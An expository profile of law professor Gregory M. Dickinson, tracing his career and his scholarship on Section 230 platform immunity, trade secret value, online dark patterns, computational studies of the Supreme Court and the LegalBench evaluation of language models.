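# Gregory M. Dickinson: career and scholarship on internet and AI law

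## From programmer and lawyer to law professor, 2006 to 2026

Gregory M. Dickinson is an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska College of Law who writes about how American law deals with the internet and artificial intelligence. He worked as a programmer for a year before law school and later practiced law in Boston and in Rochester, New York. His articles cover when internet companies should be liable for what their users post, what the law can do about websites that trick their customers, whether AI needs its own statutes, and what computers can find in large collections of court decisions. On his Nebraska faculty page, Dickinson describes his subject as "the interaction between private law and technology." Private law governs how people and firms deal with one another (contracts, property, injuries), as opposed to criminal law or the work of government agencies.

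Much of private law is common law, which judges develop case by case. When a court decides a dispute, it gives its reasons, and later courts either follow the ruling in similar cases or explain why the case before them is different. Over time, these decisions establish rules. A statute is a law enacted by a legislature, and it overrides the common law where the two conflict. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation, for which the injured person can sue. Most tort law is common law, but statutes often supplement it. Dickinson's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, describes how common-law, statutory and private rules fit together in consumer protection. For instance, a customer whom a seller has lied to may have a common-law claim for fraud and a second claim under a state consumer statute.

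Dickinson's work has dealt with Section 230 since his student days. The statute, which Congress passed in 1996, generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. If a user posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the user but usually not the website.

### Software, law school and practice

Dickinson earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Houghton College, now Houghton University, in 2006. He then worked for a year as a programmer and analyst at Computer Sciences Corporation, an information-technology services company, in Egg Harbor Township, New Jersey. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010.

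At Harvard, Dickinson was executive editor of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, a student-run journal known for conservative and libertarian scholarship. His 2023 curriculum vitae also lists him as its assistant articles editor and technology manager. The journal published two short pieces of his in 2010. One was a student note on Section 230, the starting point for his later articles on platform immunity. The other was a comment on *Wyeth v. Levine*, a Supreme Court case in which a patient who had lost an arm to a drug injection sued the manufacturer under state law. The Court rejected the manufacturer's argument that federal approval of the drug's label barred the suit.

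Lawyers call the issue in *Wyeth* preemption: whether federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Dickinson kept at it for some years, with two articles in 2011 and then, in October 2013, a pair of podcasts for the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The podcasts covered two decisions from earlier that year. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked a patient's claim that a generic drug was defective in design. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* it let a car owner go on with state-law claims against a towing company. This looks remote from the internet, but the question is close to the one that Section 230 raises, since that statute also stops people from bringing ordinary state-law suits that they could otherwise have brought. (The Society notes that its speaker pages imply no endorsement of the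 speaker or other relationship with him. Dickinson has since spoken at its events on AI and general law.)

His years in practice are easy to misread. On the faculty page Dickinson writes that technology-related issues in commercial law have been the focus of his practice as well as of his recent academic work. The posts that Dickinson lists in his latest curriculum vitae, which runs to May 2026, bear this out only in part:

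| Years | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Ropes & Gray, Boston | Privacy and cybersecurity |
| 2012–2014 | Harris Beach, Rochester | Labor and employment |
| 2014–2015 | U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit | Clerk to Judge Richard C. Wesley |
| 2016–2019 | Harter Secrest & Emery, Rochester | Privacy and data security |

Judging by these dates, which give only years, he spent roughly four of his six years at law firms on privacy and security and the other two on workplace disputes and advice. St. Thomas University College of Law, where he later taught, describes the same career as commercial litigation and privacy law. So he came to teaching with experience in one area of technology law, privacy, where much of the work is advising clients on how to comply with data rules. In December 2018 he explained the European Union's data-protection regulation to a meeting of college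 security staff in upstate New York. Nothing in the list suggests that he practiced in platform immunity, the subject he would soon write about most.

Dickinson clerked for Judge Wesley of the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A clerk to an appeals judge is usually a young lawyer who spends a year researching the judge's cases and helping to draft opinions. Wesley's chambers were in Geneseo, a small town south of Rochester.

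### Academic posts

Dickinson was still a full-time lawyer when he received his first academic title. From 2016 to 2018 he was a nonresident fellow at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law in Chicago. Nonresident fellows are affiliated with a university but live and work elsewhere. Terms vary, but they are typically invited to workshops and have colleagues who will read their drafts, and they seldom teach regularly. The post is a way for a practicing lawyer who wants to become a professor to start publishing before getting an academic job. In February 2017 Dickinson attended a workshop for junior law-and-technology faculty at Ohio State, and in 2019 he published a computational study of oral argument in the Supreme Court.

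In the fall of 2019, the year he left Harter Secrest & Emery, he became a fellow of the Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology, a post he still holds. His curriculum vitae gives his title as "Fellow", but Stanford Law School lists him as a "Non-Residential Fellow", so this too is an affiliation rather than a full-time job. The fellowship was his only listed position until 2021.

That year he joined St. Thomas University College of Law in Miami Gardens, Florida, as an assistant professor, usually the entry-level rank in an American academic career. He taught torts, property, internet law and trade secrets. In 2024 he won the school's award for 1L (first-year) Professor of the Year and moved to Nebraska.

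Both schools have given him the title of assistant professor of law "and, by courtesy, Computer Science". A courtesy appointment is a secondary title in a department whose subject overlaps with the professor's own. The home department normally remains the employer, assigns teaching and decides on promotion. Dickinson's courtesy title reflects his degree, his year as a programmer and his research with data.

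His Nebraska courses have become more general. In September 2024 Dickinson (2024) listed contracts, unfair competition and remedies, which covers what a court can order for the winning side. By May 2025 Dickinson (2025) had added a course called The Common Law and expanded unfair competition to include business torts, which are wrongs that firms commit against one another in trade. He still teaches all four. None has the internet or AI in its name, though he had taught internet law in Florida. Law schools assign courses according to what they need covered, so this proves little about his interests, but it fits the view he has come to hold that old, general rules can deal with most new technology.

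Dickinson's biographies show a similar shift, with the later ones giving the common law a larger part in his research. The biography on the Stanford page, which dates from his time in Florida, describes him as "developing legal frameworks to govern the internet, big data, and other emerging technologies" and proposing reforms to existing regulation. The later biographies at St. Thomas and Nebraska give his main interest as how the common law responds to innovation and can complement the statutes and regulations layered on top of it. Faculty biographies are weak evidence, however, because people rewrite them for many reasons.

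During the 2025–2026 academic year, Dickinson held one more nonresident post, at the Bech-Loughlin First Amendment Center of the University of Texas School of Law. His full title was Murry & Polly Bowden Nonresident Fellow, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), his article against special laws for AI. At the fellows' retreat in May 2026, he presented a paper on compelled commercial disclosure, meaning laws that require businesses to give their customers certain information.

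### Current title and the question of ICLE

Dickinson's full title at Nebraska is Schmid Professor for Excellence in Research, Assistant Professor of Law and, by courtesy, Computer Science. The Schmid title is missing from his curriculum vitae, but it appears on his faculty page and, as of July 2026, in the University of Nebraska College of Law's *Faculty Directory*. It is a research honor that goes with his existing rank, not a promotion to full professor. Brandon J. Johnson, another assistant professor at the college, also holds a Schmid research professorship. In August 2026 Lawfare, a website on law and national security to which Dickinson has contributed, still listed him as an assistant professor at Nebraska. There is no public sign of a promotion or a move in the autumn of 2026.

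Dickinson presented *Law Proofing the Future* in October 2025 at a fellows' meeting of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that applies economics to questions of regulation, and thanked the participants in print. In May 2026 he took another paper, on consumer protection, to an ICLE workshop. It is unclear whether he was a fellow himself. He lists no ICLE position, and ICLE did not list him among its affiliates in May 2026. Its page for the *Law & Economics Fellows Program* does not include him among the alumni, but it does not name the members of the 2025–2026 group.

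The distinction matters because readers of an argument against regulation will reasonably want to know who employs the person making it. Even a place in the fellows program would have been a modest tie, since fellows meet monthly to discuss articles, write two reviews for ICLE's blog and receive a small honorarium.

### Trade secrets

Dickinson also does unpaid work for his profession. He has reviewed manuscripts or proposals for Cambridge University Press and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, among others. Since 2024 he has served on American Bar Association teams that visit law schools and on the Uniform Law Commission's trade secrets committee, which is the service closest to his scholarship.

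The Uniform Law Commission is a body of more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors whom the states and several other US jurisdictions appoint. It cannot make law, but it drafts model statutes that state legislatures may enact. The best known is the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of American sales law. In July 2025, the Commission announced in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) a committee to update the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which dates from 1979 and was last amended in 1985. A study committee considers whether a new law is worth drafting, and a drafting committee writes it. Dickinson's service began the year before the announcement, so he may have joined at the study stage. Drafting committees consist of commissioners, but outside advisers and observers also take part, and Dickinson does not specify his role.

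A trade secret is information that a business profits from keeping to itself, such as a formula or a manufacturing process. The book chapter *Independent Economic Value* (2023) sets out the test used by both the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Every state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Act, so a problem with this phrase affects nearly the whole country.

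In *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, Dickinson (2026) argues that a trade secret's value is the extra profit a firm makes because its competitors lack the information. Courts sometimes ask instead whether the information is valuable in the abstract, and accept evidence about the plaintiff alone, such as what it spent on development or the fact that it still uses the information. Suppose a firm spends millions on a process and uses it every day, but the process is no better than the one its rivals already have. A rival who stole it would gain nothing, yet a court that looks at the spending may find a trade secret where, on Dickinson's view, there is none.

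The word "independent" causes a separate problem, because some courts interpret it as a question of whether the information is useful by itself or only in combination with other information. Dickinson attributes these problems partly to the statutes' repetitive and vague definitions and partly to the difficulty of proving what a secret is worth. As a result, he argues, firms can use trade secret suits to protect their investments as such, and court orders then restrain competition without encouraging innovation. Weak claims also make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

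He proposes explaining what "independent" does in the phrase and replacing "value" with "economic advantage", so that a plaintiff would have to show an actual or potential advantage from the ignorance of competitors who could use the information. This seems clearer, though it would not make the proof much easier. Development costs would still matter somewhat under the new test, since a process that was expensive to invent may also be expensive for a rival to reinvent, and the resulting delay is the advantage Dickinson wants courts to measure.

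He presented the article in March 2026 at a University of Missouri symposium on the federal act's first ten years. The Uniform Act is open for redrafting, so the proposal could be adopted there, but at least twenty states must vote for a new text at the Commission's annual meeting before it can go to the state legislatures. Only Congress could change the wording of the federal act.

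## Narrowing the legal immunity of internet platforms, 2010 to 2026

Most disputes over Section 230 concern subsection (c)(1), a single 26-word sentence. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any website, app or internet provider. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

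Courts have turned Section 230(c)(1) into a defense with three elements, which Dickinson drew from the case law in his student note, *An Interpretive Framework for Narrower Immunity Under Section 230* (2010). The defendant must be an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher, and the content must have come from someone else. A restaurant's defamation suit against a review site over a customer's post meets all three. A separate provision, (c)(2), protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual-property claims.

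### The law before Section 230

In *Section 230: A Juridical History*, Dickinson (2025) traces the statute to an old problem in defamation law. At common law, a person who repeated a defamatory statement was as liable as the one who first made it, even if they had no reason to doubt it. The rule restrained gossip but suited newspapers poorly, because they printed Associated Press dispatches about distant events that local editors could not check. After some disagreement, courts settled on the wire service defense, which made a newspaper liable for a dispatch only if it had been careless or worse in printing it. Judges later extended the defense to radio and television. Bookstores and libraries had similar protection and were liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory.

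Two early internet cases applied these rules and reached different results. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter on CompuServe's network had called a competitor a "start-up scam". The court treated CompuServe as a distributor and held that it was not liable because it had no reason to know of the statement. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held Prodigy liable for a user's message-board post because Prodigy promoted itself as family-friendly and screened out offensive content. The court reasoned that filtering some posts made Prodigy the publisher of all of them.

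After that decision, an online service could protect itself only by reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wanted services to keep pornography away from children and feared the ruling would discourage them from trying. They proposed the bill that became Section 230 about a month later.

### How the courts broadened the immunity

Dickinson argues that judges resolved each ambiguity in the statute in favor of the platforms, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s. They could have read it as doing little more than overriding *Stratton Oakmont*. He questions three of their choices.

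Courts have generally read Section 230(c)(1) to protect a site whether or not it screens anything, which makes (c)(2) almost redundant. That is odd in a subsection headed "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material". Dickinson finds it plausible, perhaps more plausible, that (c)(2) was the main protection and that (c)(1) only restated the older principle that someone who merely provides access to a text is not its publisher.

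Courts also protected services that know what they are hosting. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a user posted advertisements for shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the plaintiff's telephone number. The plaintiff complained and AOL failed to remove them, but the Fourth Circuit held AOL immune, although a bookstore that kept selling a book it knew to be defamatory could have been liable. The judges worried about a "heckler's veto", in which platforms that could be liable after a complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about, because deleting takes less work than investigating. Dickinson takes this worry seriously but thinks that "publisher" most likely had its common-law meaning, which excludes distributors. The Fourth Circuit had rejected that reading because it considered distributors publishers too, since publication is an element of any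 defamation claim against them.

Dickinson is more troubled that courts have extended the immunity to claims that have little to do with publishing. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), three girls whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage alleged that the company had designed the site to help traffickers. According to their complaint, Backpage removed police sting advertisements and stripped identifying data from photographs. The First Circuit dismissed the case because the traffickers, not Backpage, had written the advertisements. Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 to allow certain sex-trafficking claims, but the same reasoning still applies to other kinds of wrongdoing.

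Dickinson considers these readings defensible but questionable. Much of his complaint is that judges settled the doctrine before smartphones and the gig economy existed, which is a milder charge than misreading the statute. One could reply that Congress, which stepped in over sex trafficking, could have corrected the rest and chose not to.

### From shared responsibility to a moderation test

Dickinson addressed his first proposal, in the 2010 note, to judges. He objected that courts were protecting even direct participants in wrongdoing, as long as someone else had written the words. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), for example, AOL was immune from a suit over a gossip column it had contracted for. His solution relied on the word "responsible" in the definition of a content provider. He argued that Congress enacted that definition against a background of common-law rules on when one person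 is liable for another's wrong, and did not mean to abolish them all. One such rule is concert of action, which makes people who join in a common plan liable for what the others do to carry it out. A website that conspired with its users would therefore be partly responsible for their posts and would lose its immunity.

Eleven years later, in *Rebooting Internet Immunity*, Dickinson (2021) asked instead what a lawsuit would require the company to do. The paper begins with a shooting at a Wisconsin spa in 2012. A man under a court order not to possess firearms found a private seller through Armslist.com, bought a pistol and killed his wife and two other women. His wife's daughter sued Armslist. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred the case, without considering how careful the site had been.

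Dickinson compares this with an Ohio decision from 1994, in which teenagers had stolen guns from a gun show and shot two police officers. The Ohio court examined whether the promoter could have foreseen the shootings and whether its precautions were adequate, and it let the officers' claim proceed. He does not say that Armslist should have lost. His objection is that nobody reached the question because the business was online. (The article discloses that he had represented members of Congress in a Wisconsin Supreme Court case on related matters, so platform immunity was not wholly absent from his practice.)

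Dickinson proposed that Congress amend (c)(1) so that a service would be immune only where preventing the harm would require it to "review and moderate information provided by another information content provider." If the company could have prevented the harm in another way, such as by redesigning its app, the plaintiff could sue over that failure under ordinary law, but still not over a failure to moderate what other people post. His example is an app that connects patients with doctors. An injured patient could sue the company for not checking that the doctor had a license, but not for failing to review the doctor's advice.

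### The test applied to Snapchat

*Lemmon v. Snap* shows how this would work. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo, and teenagers used it while driving over 100 miles per hour. The plaintiffs alleged that Snap, the app's maker, knew of many accidents and negligently failed to redesign the filter. A federal trial court dismissed the suit in 2020, reasoning that Snap had not authored any content.

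Under Dickinson's test, the judge would ask whether Snap had to review its users' messages to prevent the crash. It did not, because it could have removed the filter or disabled it in a moving car. Snap would therefore have no immunity, but the plaintiffs might still lose, because tort law would require them to prove that the company owed the victims a duty of care, that the design was unreasonable and that it caused the crash.

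The Ninth Circuit revived the suit under the existing statute in 2021, soon after the article appeared, treating the claim as one against the maker of a product rather than a publisher. The court also asks whether the legal duty at issue would require a company to monitor third-party content. It had used that test, which is close to Dickinson's own, in 2019. Much of what he wanted Congress to enact was therefore already available in the western states, where many of the largest platforms are based.

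His test also helps victims less than *Lemmon* might suggest. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a man posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs, and strangers began to contact her for sex. Yahoo promised to take the profiles down but left them up for another two months. Dickinson would keep Yahoo immune for failing to find the profiles, and even for ignoring complaints about them, since reviewing complaints is itself a heavy burden. He would allow a suit only over the broken promise. The Ninth Circuit reached much the same result on different grounds, barring her negligence claim but letting her pursue the promise under contract principles.

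Cases are harder when design and moderation overlap. A plaintiff can describe almost any failure to remove harmful posts as a missing safety feature. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2018), a man whose former boyfriend had used a dating app to harass him complained, among other things, that the app lacked safeguards. A tool for excluding abusive users is a design choice, but a company can hardly run one without looking at what the accused user has posted. Dickinson asks judges to separate design claims from moderation claims but, apart from the medical app example, gives them little guidance on how to do so.

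### Turning from Congress to the courts

When the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma* in 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a statement urging his colleagues to consider, in a suitable case, whether lower courts had gone beyond the text of Section 230. Dickinson (2022) responded in *Toward Textual Internet Immunity*, arguing that if judges created the broad immunity, they can also narrow it. The Supreme Court had never interpreted the statute, so the thirteen federal appeals courts and fifty state high courts were free to interpret it themselves.

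As in 2021, he wanted to end the immunity for claims not directly related to publication, such as product defects and conspiracy. But he now also favored a reading under which companies could be liable for unlawful content that they knowingly leave up or intentionally curate, because they are then in some sense "responsible" for it. A year earlier he had rejected liability based on knowledge because it would lead platforms to delete whatever users reported.

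He still insisted in 2022 that courts must not make platforms review every complaint. The two positions seem hard to reconcile, since platforms usually learn about a post through complaints. A court judgment that a post is defamatory would give a platform clear knowledge without much investigation, but few complaints come with one.

*The Internet Immunity Escape Hatch*, also from 2022, discusses at greater length how courts could reform the law when Congress cannot agree on a new one. Dickinson later described the article as collecting the various proposals, explaining the obstacles to legislation and listing the interpretations open to judges. It thus moves from one preferred reading of the statute to the range of readings that courts could adopt without an amendment.

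The 2024 essay *Beyond Social Media Analogues* addresses a related dispute, over Texas and Florida laws that restrict how social media companies moderate content. Dickinson warns courts against deciding such cases by analogy to older media and urges them to develop doctrine for the particular problems of social media. His emphasis differs from 2021, when he wanted courts to treat online businesses like comparable offline businesses.

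By contrast, *A Juridical History* is meant as a guide for reformers and offers no new test. Dickinson does say in it that broad reform will eventually be necessary and is most likely to come from the Supreme Court. In the abstract of a handbook chapter on social media immunity, which LexBlog reproduced, he describes the modern controversy as "less about first principles than about fit". That fairly describes his own position since 2021, as he accepts the immunity for publishing but objects to its use elsewhere.

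### Recommendation algorithms

Dickinson finds the clearest recent examples of poor fit in suits over the algorithms that choose what each user sees. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), relatives of people killed in terrorist attacks in Israel alleged that Facebook's algorithms had steered Hamas material to the attackers and helped to connect people of similar ideology. The Second Circuit held Facebook immune because arranging other people's content is part of what a publisher does. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed, comparing Facebook to an acquaintance who reads your work, decides that you would get along with another author and sends you a link to her writings. He argued that the acquaintance might be called a matchmaker but would not be the publisher of her work.

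Dickinson uses Katzmann's example to argue that publication is the wrong question, but he does not say that Facebook should have been liable. In 2025 he still listed liability for algorithmic amplification among the open issues. His 2021 test gives no clear answer. Facebook could change its algorithm, which sounds like redesign, but to keep Hamas material out of people's feeds it would first have to identify that material, which is moderation. The 2022 essay would expose to liability a company that intentionally curates unlawful content, but an algorithm that ranks every post by predicted interest may not fit that description.

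The courts are divided as well. The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Gonzalez v. Google* but declined to decide it in May 2023, after finding in a companion case that similar plaintiffs had no plausible terrorism claim. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated a platform's algorithmic selections as its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. The immunity remains strong elsewhere. *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in April the Ninth Circuit applied the immunity to a suit alleging that anti-Rohingya content on Facebook incited violence in Myanmar.

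### Generative AI

Dickinson has written much less about generative AI under Section 230. *A Juridical History* discusses the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would withdraw the immunity from claims based on a company's use of generative AI. He places it among the bills that threaten the immunity to make technology companies act on some other problem, in this case deepfakes. He thinks such bills are unlikely to produce coherent rules. In his view, Congress should either keep the immunity for all internet companies, if it is good policy, or abolish it.

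He does not say whether the current text protects the output of a large language model. His criticism of the bill does not imply either view, because a person can oppose a special exception for AI and still believe that the general rule already excludes AI output.

Others have taken sides on whether the statute protects generative AI. Matt Perault, a technology-policy researcher, argued in Lawfare in 2023 that courts would probably not protect ChatGPT, because a model that composes text is at least partly responsible for developing it. This concerned him because he expected companies at risk of constant lawsuits to restrict their products. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the statute, also said that year that it does not cover generative AI. They had meant to protect services that host other people's speech, not those that help to create it. Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology-industry group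 Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt that the statute does apply, because a chatbot responds to the user's prompt by drawing on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it generates a snippet. She also argued that exposing developers to lawsuits would hold the technology back.

The definition of a content provider seems to support Perault and the authors. A model that quotes a web page passes on someone else's words, but when it generates an accusation that appears in neither the prompt nor any source, it is hard to name another content provider. Whether the company would then owe damages is a separate question of tort law.

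### The cost of being sued

The main objection to narrowing the immunity is that its value lies in ending cases early. The defense usually depends on one fact, who wrote the content, so a judge can often dismiss a suit on the complaint alone. The defendant then avoids discovery, the expensive stage in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, interviewed defense lawyers for a 2019 report and concluded that Section 230 would be far less effective if startups could not rely on it before settling became cheaper than winning. A weak claim that survives for a year may damage a small forum as much as a strong one.

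Dickinson replies that judges could also apply his test early in most cases. In *Kimzey v. Yelp!* (2016), a locksmith sued over two negative reviews and argued that Yelp's star ratings made the company responsible for them. Yelp could have prevented the harm only by checking whether the reviews were true, so a judge applying Dickinson's test could dismiss the case as quickly as under current law. He adds that stores, manufacturers and newspapers survive without Section 230 immunity, and that technology companies' litigation costs are in line with those of other industries, according to the limited data available.

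He also disputes a 2017 estimate by the economist Christian Dippon that weaker immunity would eliminate 425,000 jobs. Dippon based his estimate of litigation costs on a $41.5 million copyright verdict and did not account for cases that companies would win on other grounds.

These answers work better for large companies than for small ones. A store does not publish the remarks of thousands of strangers, and Dickinson notes that small blogs usually lack the resources to deal with problematic posts. The other defenses he relies on are also less certain than immunity. He cites a Georgia appeals court decision rejecting a suit over Snapchat's speed filter because Snap owed the victim no duty, but the Georgia Supreme Court reversed it in 2022.

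A ruling on August 10, 2026 made the timing of a Section 230 victory more important. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals, school districts and states allege that Facebook, Instagram and other platforms encourage addictive behavior in young people. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta and TikTok appealed before the case ended, which federal law permits only in a few situations, such as when a defendant has a right not to stand trial. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the court that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit".

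Meta had relied on another part of the statute, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the judges concluded that those words only displace state law and do not create a right to avoid trial. They noted that Congress has explicitly granted immunity from suit when it wanted to, and they agreed with the Tenth Circuit, which reached the same conclusion in 2016.

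The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized the decision. EFF (2026) wrote that immunity from suit exists so that a defendant can leave a case as early as possible. It also argued that the court had made part of the statute redundant and had dismissed its own earlier references to immunity from suit as loose wording. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges had not decided whether Section 230 bars the claims, a question the companies can appeal once the trial court has finished.

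After the ruling, a site can still have a case dismissed before discovery if it persuades the trial judge. If it fails, it must normally litigate to final judgment before an appeals court reviews its defense, unless it gets special permission to appeal sooner, which the trial judge had refused Meta at an earlier stage. Meta can afford to keep litigating, but a small site may have to settle, leaving a mistaken first ruling uncorrected. Such mistakes would probably become more common under a test like Dickinson's, because judges would have to decide at the outset whether a claim is really about design or moderation.

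## Online deception and the study of law with data, 2011 to 2026

Dickinson has also used data to study courts, and since 2022 he has written about websites that trick their customers. The computational work is the smaller of the two lines of research and began with a count of Supreme Court votes. He describes it on his faculty page as a way to see the legal system more systematically and to guide reform.

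### How the justices vote on preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is simplest when a company cannot obey both. Obstacle preemption applies in a harder case, when a company could obey both but the state law would frustrate what Congress wanted. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2019), gives the example of a state law stricter than the maximum level of regulation Congress intended. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under state law because her car had no airbag. The Supreme Court held that her suit would obstruct federal regulators' deliberate policy of letting manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

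Votes in obstacle preemption cases are hard to predict. A conservative justice may want to spare businesses from state lawsuits but also to protect the states from federal interference, while a liberal justice may want to allow those lawsuits but also to support federal power. Dickinson (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Obstacle Preemption in the Supreme Court*, analyzed fifteen years of the Court's obstacle cases and found that five justices were forming a bloc against the doctrine. Surprisingly, Clarence Thomas sided with the liberal wing. He had explained in *Wyeth v. Levine* that judges should not rely on purposes Congress never wrote into a statute to displace state law.

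The finding rests on few cases and depends heavily on Justice Thomas. The Court decides only three or four preemption cases of any kind each term, according to Law & Liberty's *Federal Preemption*. Thomas's objection was also narrow. In *Bartlett*, the 2013 generic-drug case, he joined the majority against the patient because the manufacturer could not comply with both federal and state law. In a broader study of preemption, *Preemption in the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts*, Greve, Klick and colleagues (2016) found that voting in ideological blocs, once rare, had become common. The coalition Dickinson describes looks like an exception to that trend.

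### Predicting votes from questions

Scholars already knew that justices tend to ask more questions of the side they will vote against. In *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2019), Dickinson used machine learning to predict votes from the content of the questions. Such a model sorts each justice's questions in the transcripts by the side answering them and learns which words tend to precede a vote for or against that side. Researchers can then examine the words that most affect its predictions. Dickinson used his models to compare the justices' questioning styles and how they express skepticism.

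Such a model finds associations but does not show why a justice asked a question. A justice may press an advocate hard to draw out an answer that will persuade a colleague. Thomas went years at a time without asking anything, so there is almost no data from him to train a model on. In 2021 the Court added a round in which the justices take turns asking questions, so patterns in older transcripts may no longer hold.

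### LegalBench

In 2023 Neel Guha and a large group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Dickinson, published LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning in large language models. Its 162 tasks cover six kinds of reasoning, from spotting a legal issue to interpreting a contract clause. Legal professionals wrote some tasks by hand and adapted others from existing collections of contracts and court decisions. In one task, the model reads a description of a piece of evidence and decides whether it is hearsay.

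The group tested 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, but it scored only about 59% on recalling legal rules, against about 90% on giving the outcome of applying them. By late 2025 the leading models averaged roughly 85% in tests by the firm Vals AI, and the models of 2026 are stronger still. But most of the tasks are short questions with one correct answer, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can advise a client.

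Dickinson lists himself as a coauthor of LegalBench but doesn't specify what he did. One task is to identify the purpose of a judge's question at oral argument, and it is so similar to his 2019 study that the task may be his. He spoke on "Computational Tuning for Legal Corpora" at a conference in October 2023, but his curriculum vitae lists no computational article since LegalBench.

### How websites deceive

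Dickinson's articles on deception make legal arguments that rely on other people's measurements. They concern dark patterns, which are user-interface designs that pressure, confuse or deceive people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026) describes many varieties. A preselected box adds insurance to an order unless the customer unticks it. A shop may reveal a delivery fee only on the last screen, when starting again elsewhere would take longer than paying. Some subscriptions can be started with one click but take many to cancel. A false countdown timer rushes customers into buying before they compare prices.

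How common these designs are depends on the definition. Dickinson cites a 2019 survey of 11,000 shopping sites in which Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found deceptive practices on 183, including timers on 140 sites for offers that remained valid after time ran out. A 2020 study found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, but it counted any design that seemed to benefit the app instead of the user. Dickinson objects that this result is little help in judging how many designs are illegal.

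Sellers refine their designs through A/B testing, in which they show two versions of a page to different groups of users and keep the one that performs better. Software can repeat the process across thousands of groups. But a version may perform better because it confuses people. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024) gives the example of Credit Karma, which, according to a government complaint, tested two credit card advertisements. One told customers that they had excellent odds of approval and the other that they were already "pre-approved". The company chose the second, although it had not approved anyone and nearly a third of applicants were turned down.

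A company can deceive consumers without anyone there intending to. Lauren Willis argues in *Deception by Design* (2020) that algorithms optimized only for profit will inevitably deceive consumers wherever deception pays. Dickinson therefore advises app makers to interview users and find out why the winning design performed better.

Targeted advertising helps a seller find the people most likely to fall for an offer. Data brokers compile profiles from shopping histories, property records and social media, and advertisers can reach a chosen group through Google or Facebook without handling the data themselves. MOBE, a fraudulent business-training program, sold one scheme under several names, including "Patriot Funnel System" for soldiers and "Ultimate Retirement Breakthrough" for retirees.

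Dickinson doubts that any of this is more persuasive than older fraud. George C. Parker, who repeatedly sold the Brooklyn Bridge to strangers, had to set up a fake office and forge the deeds, while an online swindler only has to buy one more advertisement. Dickinson thinks that fraud has become cheaper, and that the law therefore needs more enforcement rather than a new definition of deception.

### One checkout page under two legal tests

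The existing definitions come from two main sources. At common law, a buyer who sues for fraud must show that the seller knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important in order to influence her, that she was justified in relying on it, and that she lost money as a result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces a statutory ban on deceptive practices. Under its test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to her detriment. The FTC need not prove intent, but it expects consumers to use some common sense. In 1963 it said that a bakery does not deceive the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

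Suppose a shop sells a jacket for $80. A clock beside the price counts down ten minutes to the end of a sale, but it restarts when it reaches zero, and the jacket always costs $80. A box for $6 of shipping insurance is already ticked. The customer must click "No, I enjoy paying too much" to decline the newsletter.

The clock is a false statement, so the buyer may have a fraud claim if the manager knows it is false. But she would have trouble proving a loss, because she got the jacket at its usual price. She would have to show that without the clock she would have bought a cheaper one or none. If the shop had bought a ready-made timer and carelessly failed to check how it worked, she might also be unable to prove that the manager knew the clock was false. The FTC would not have to prove loss or knowledge, only that the clock would probably mislead reasonable shoppers about whether they had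 time to look elsewhere.

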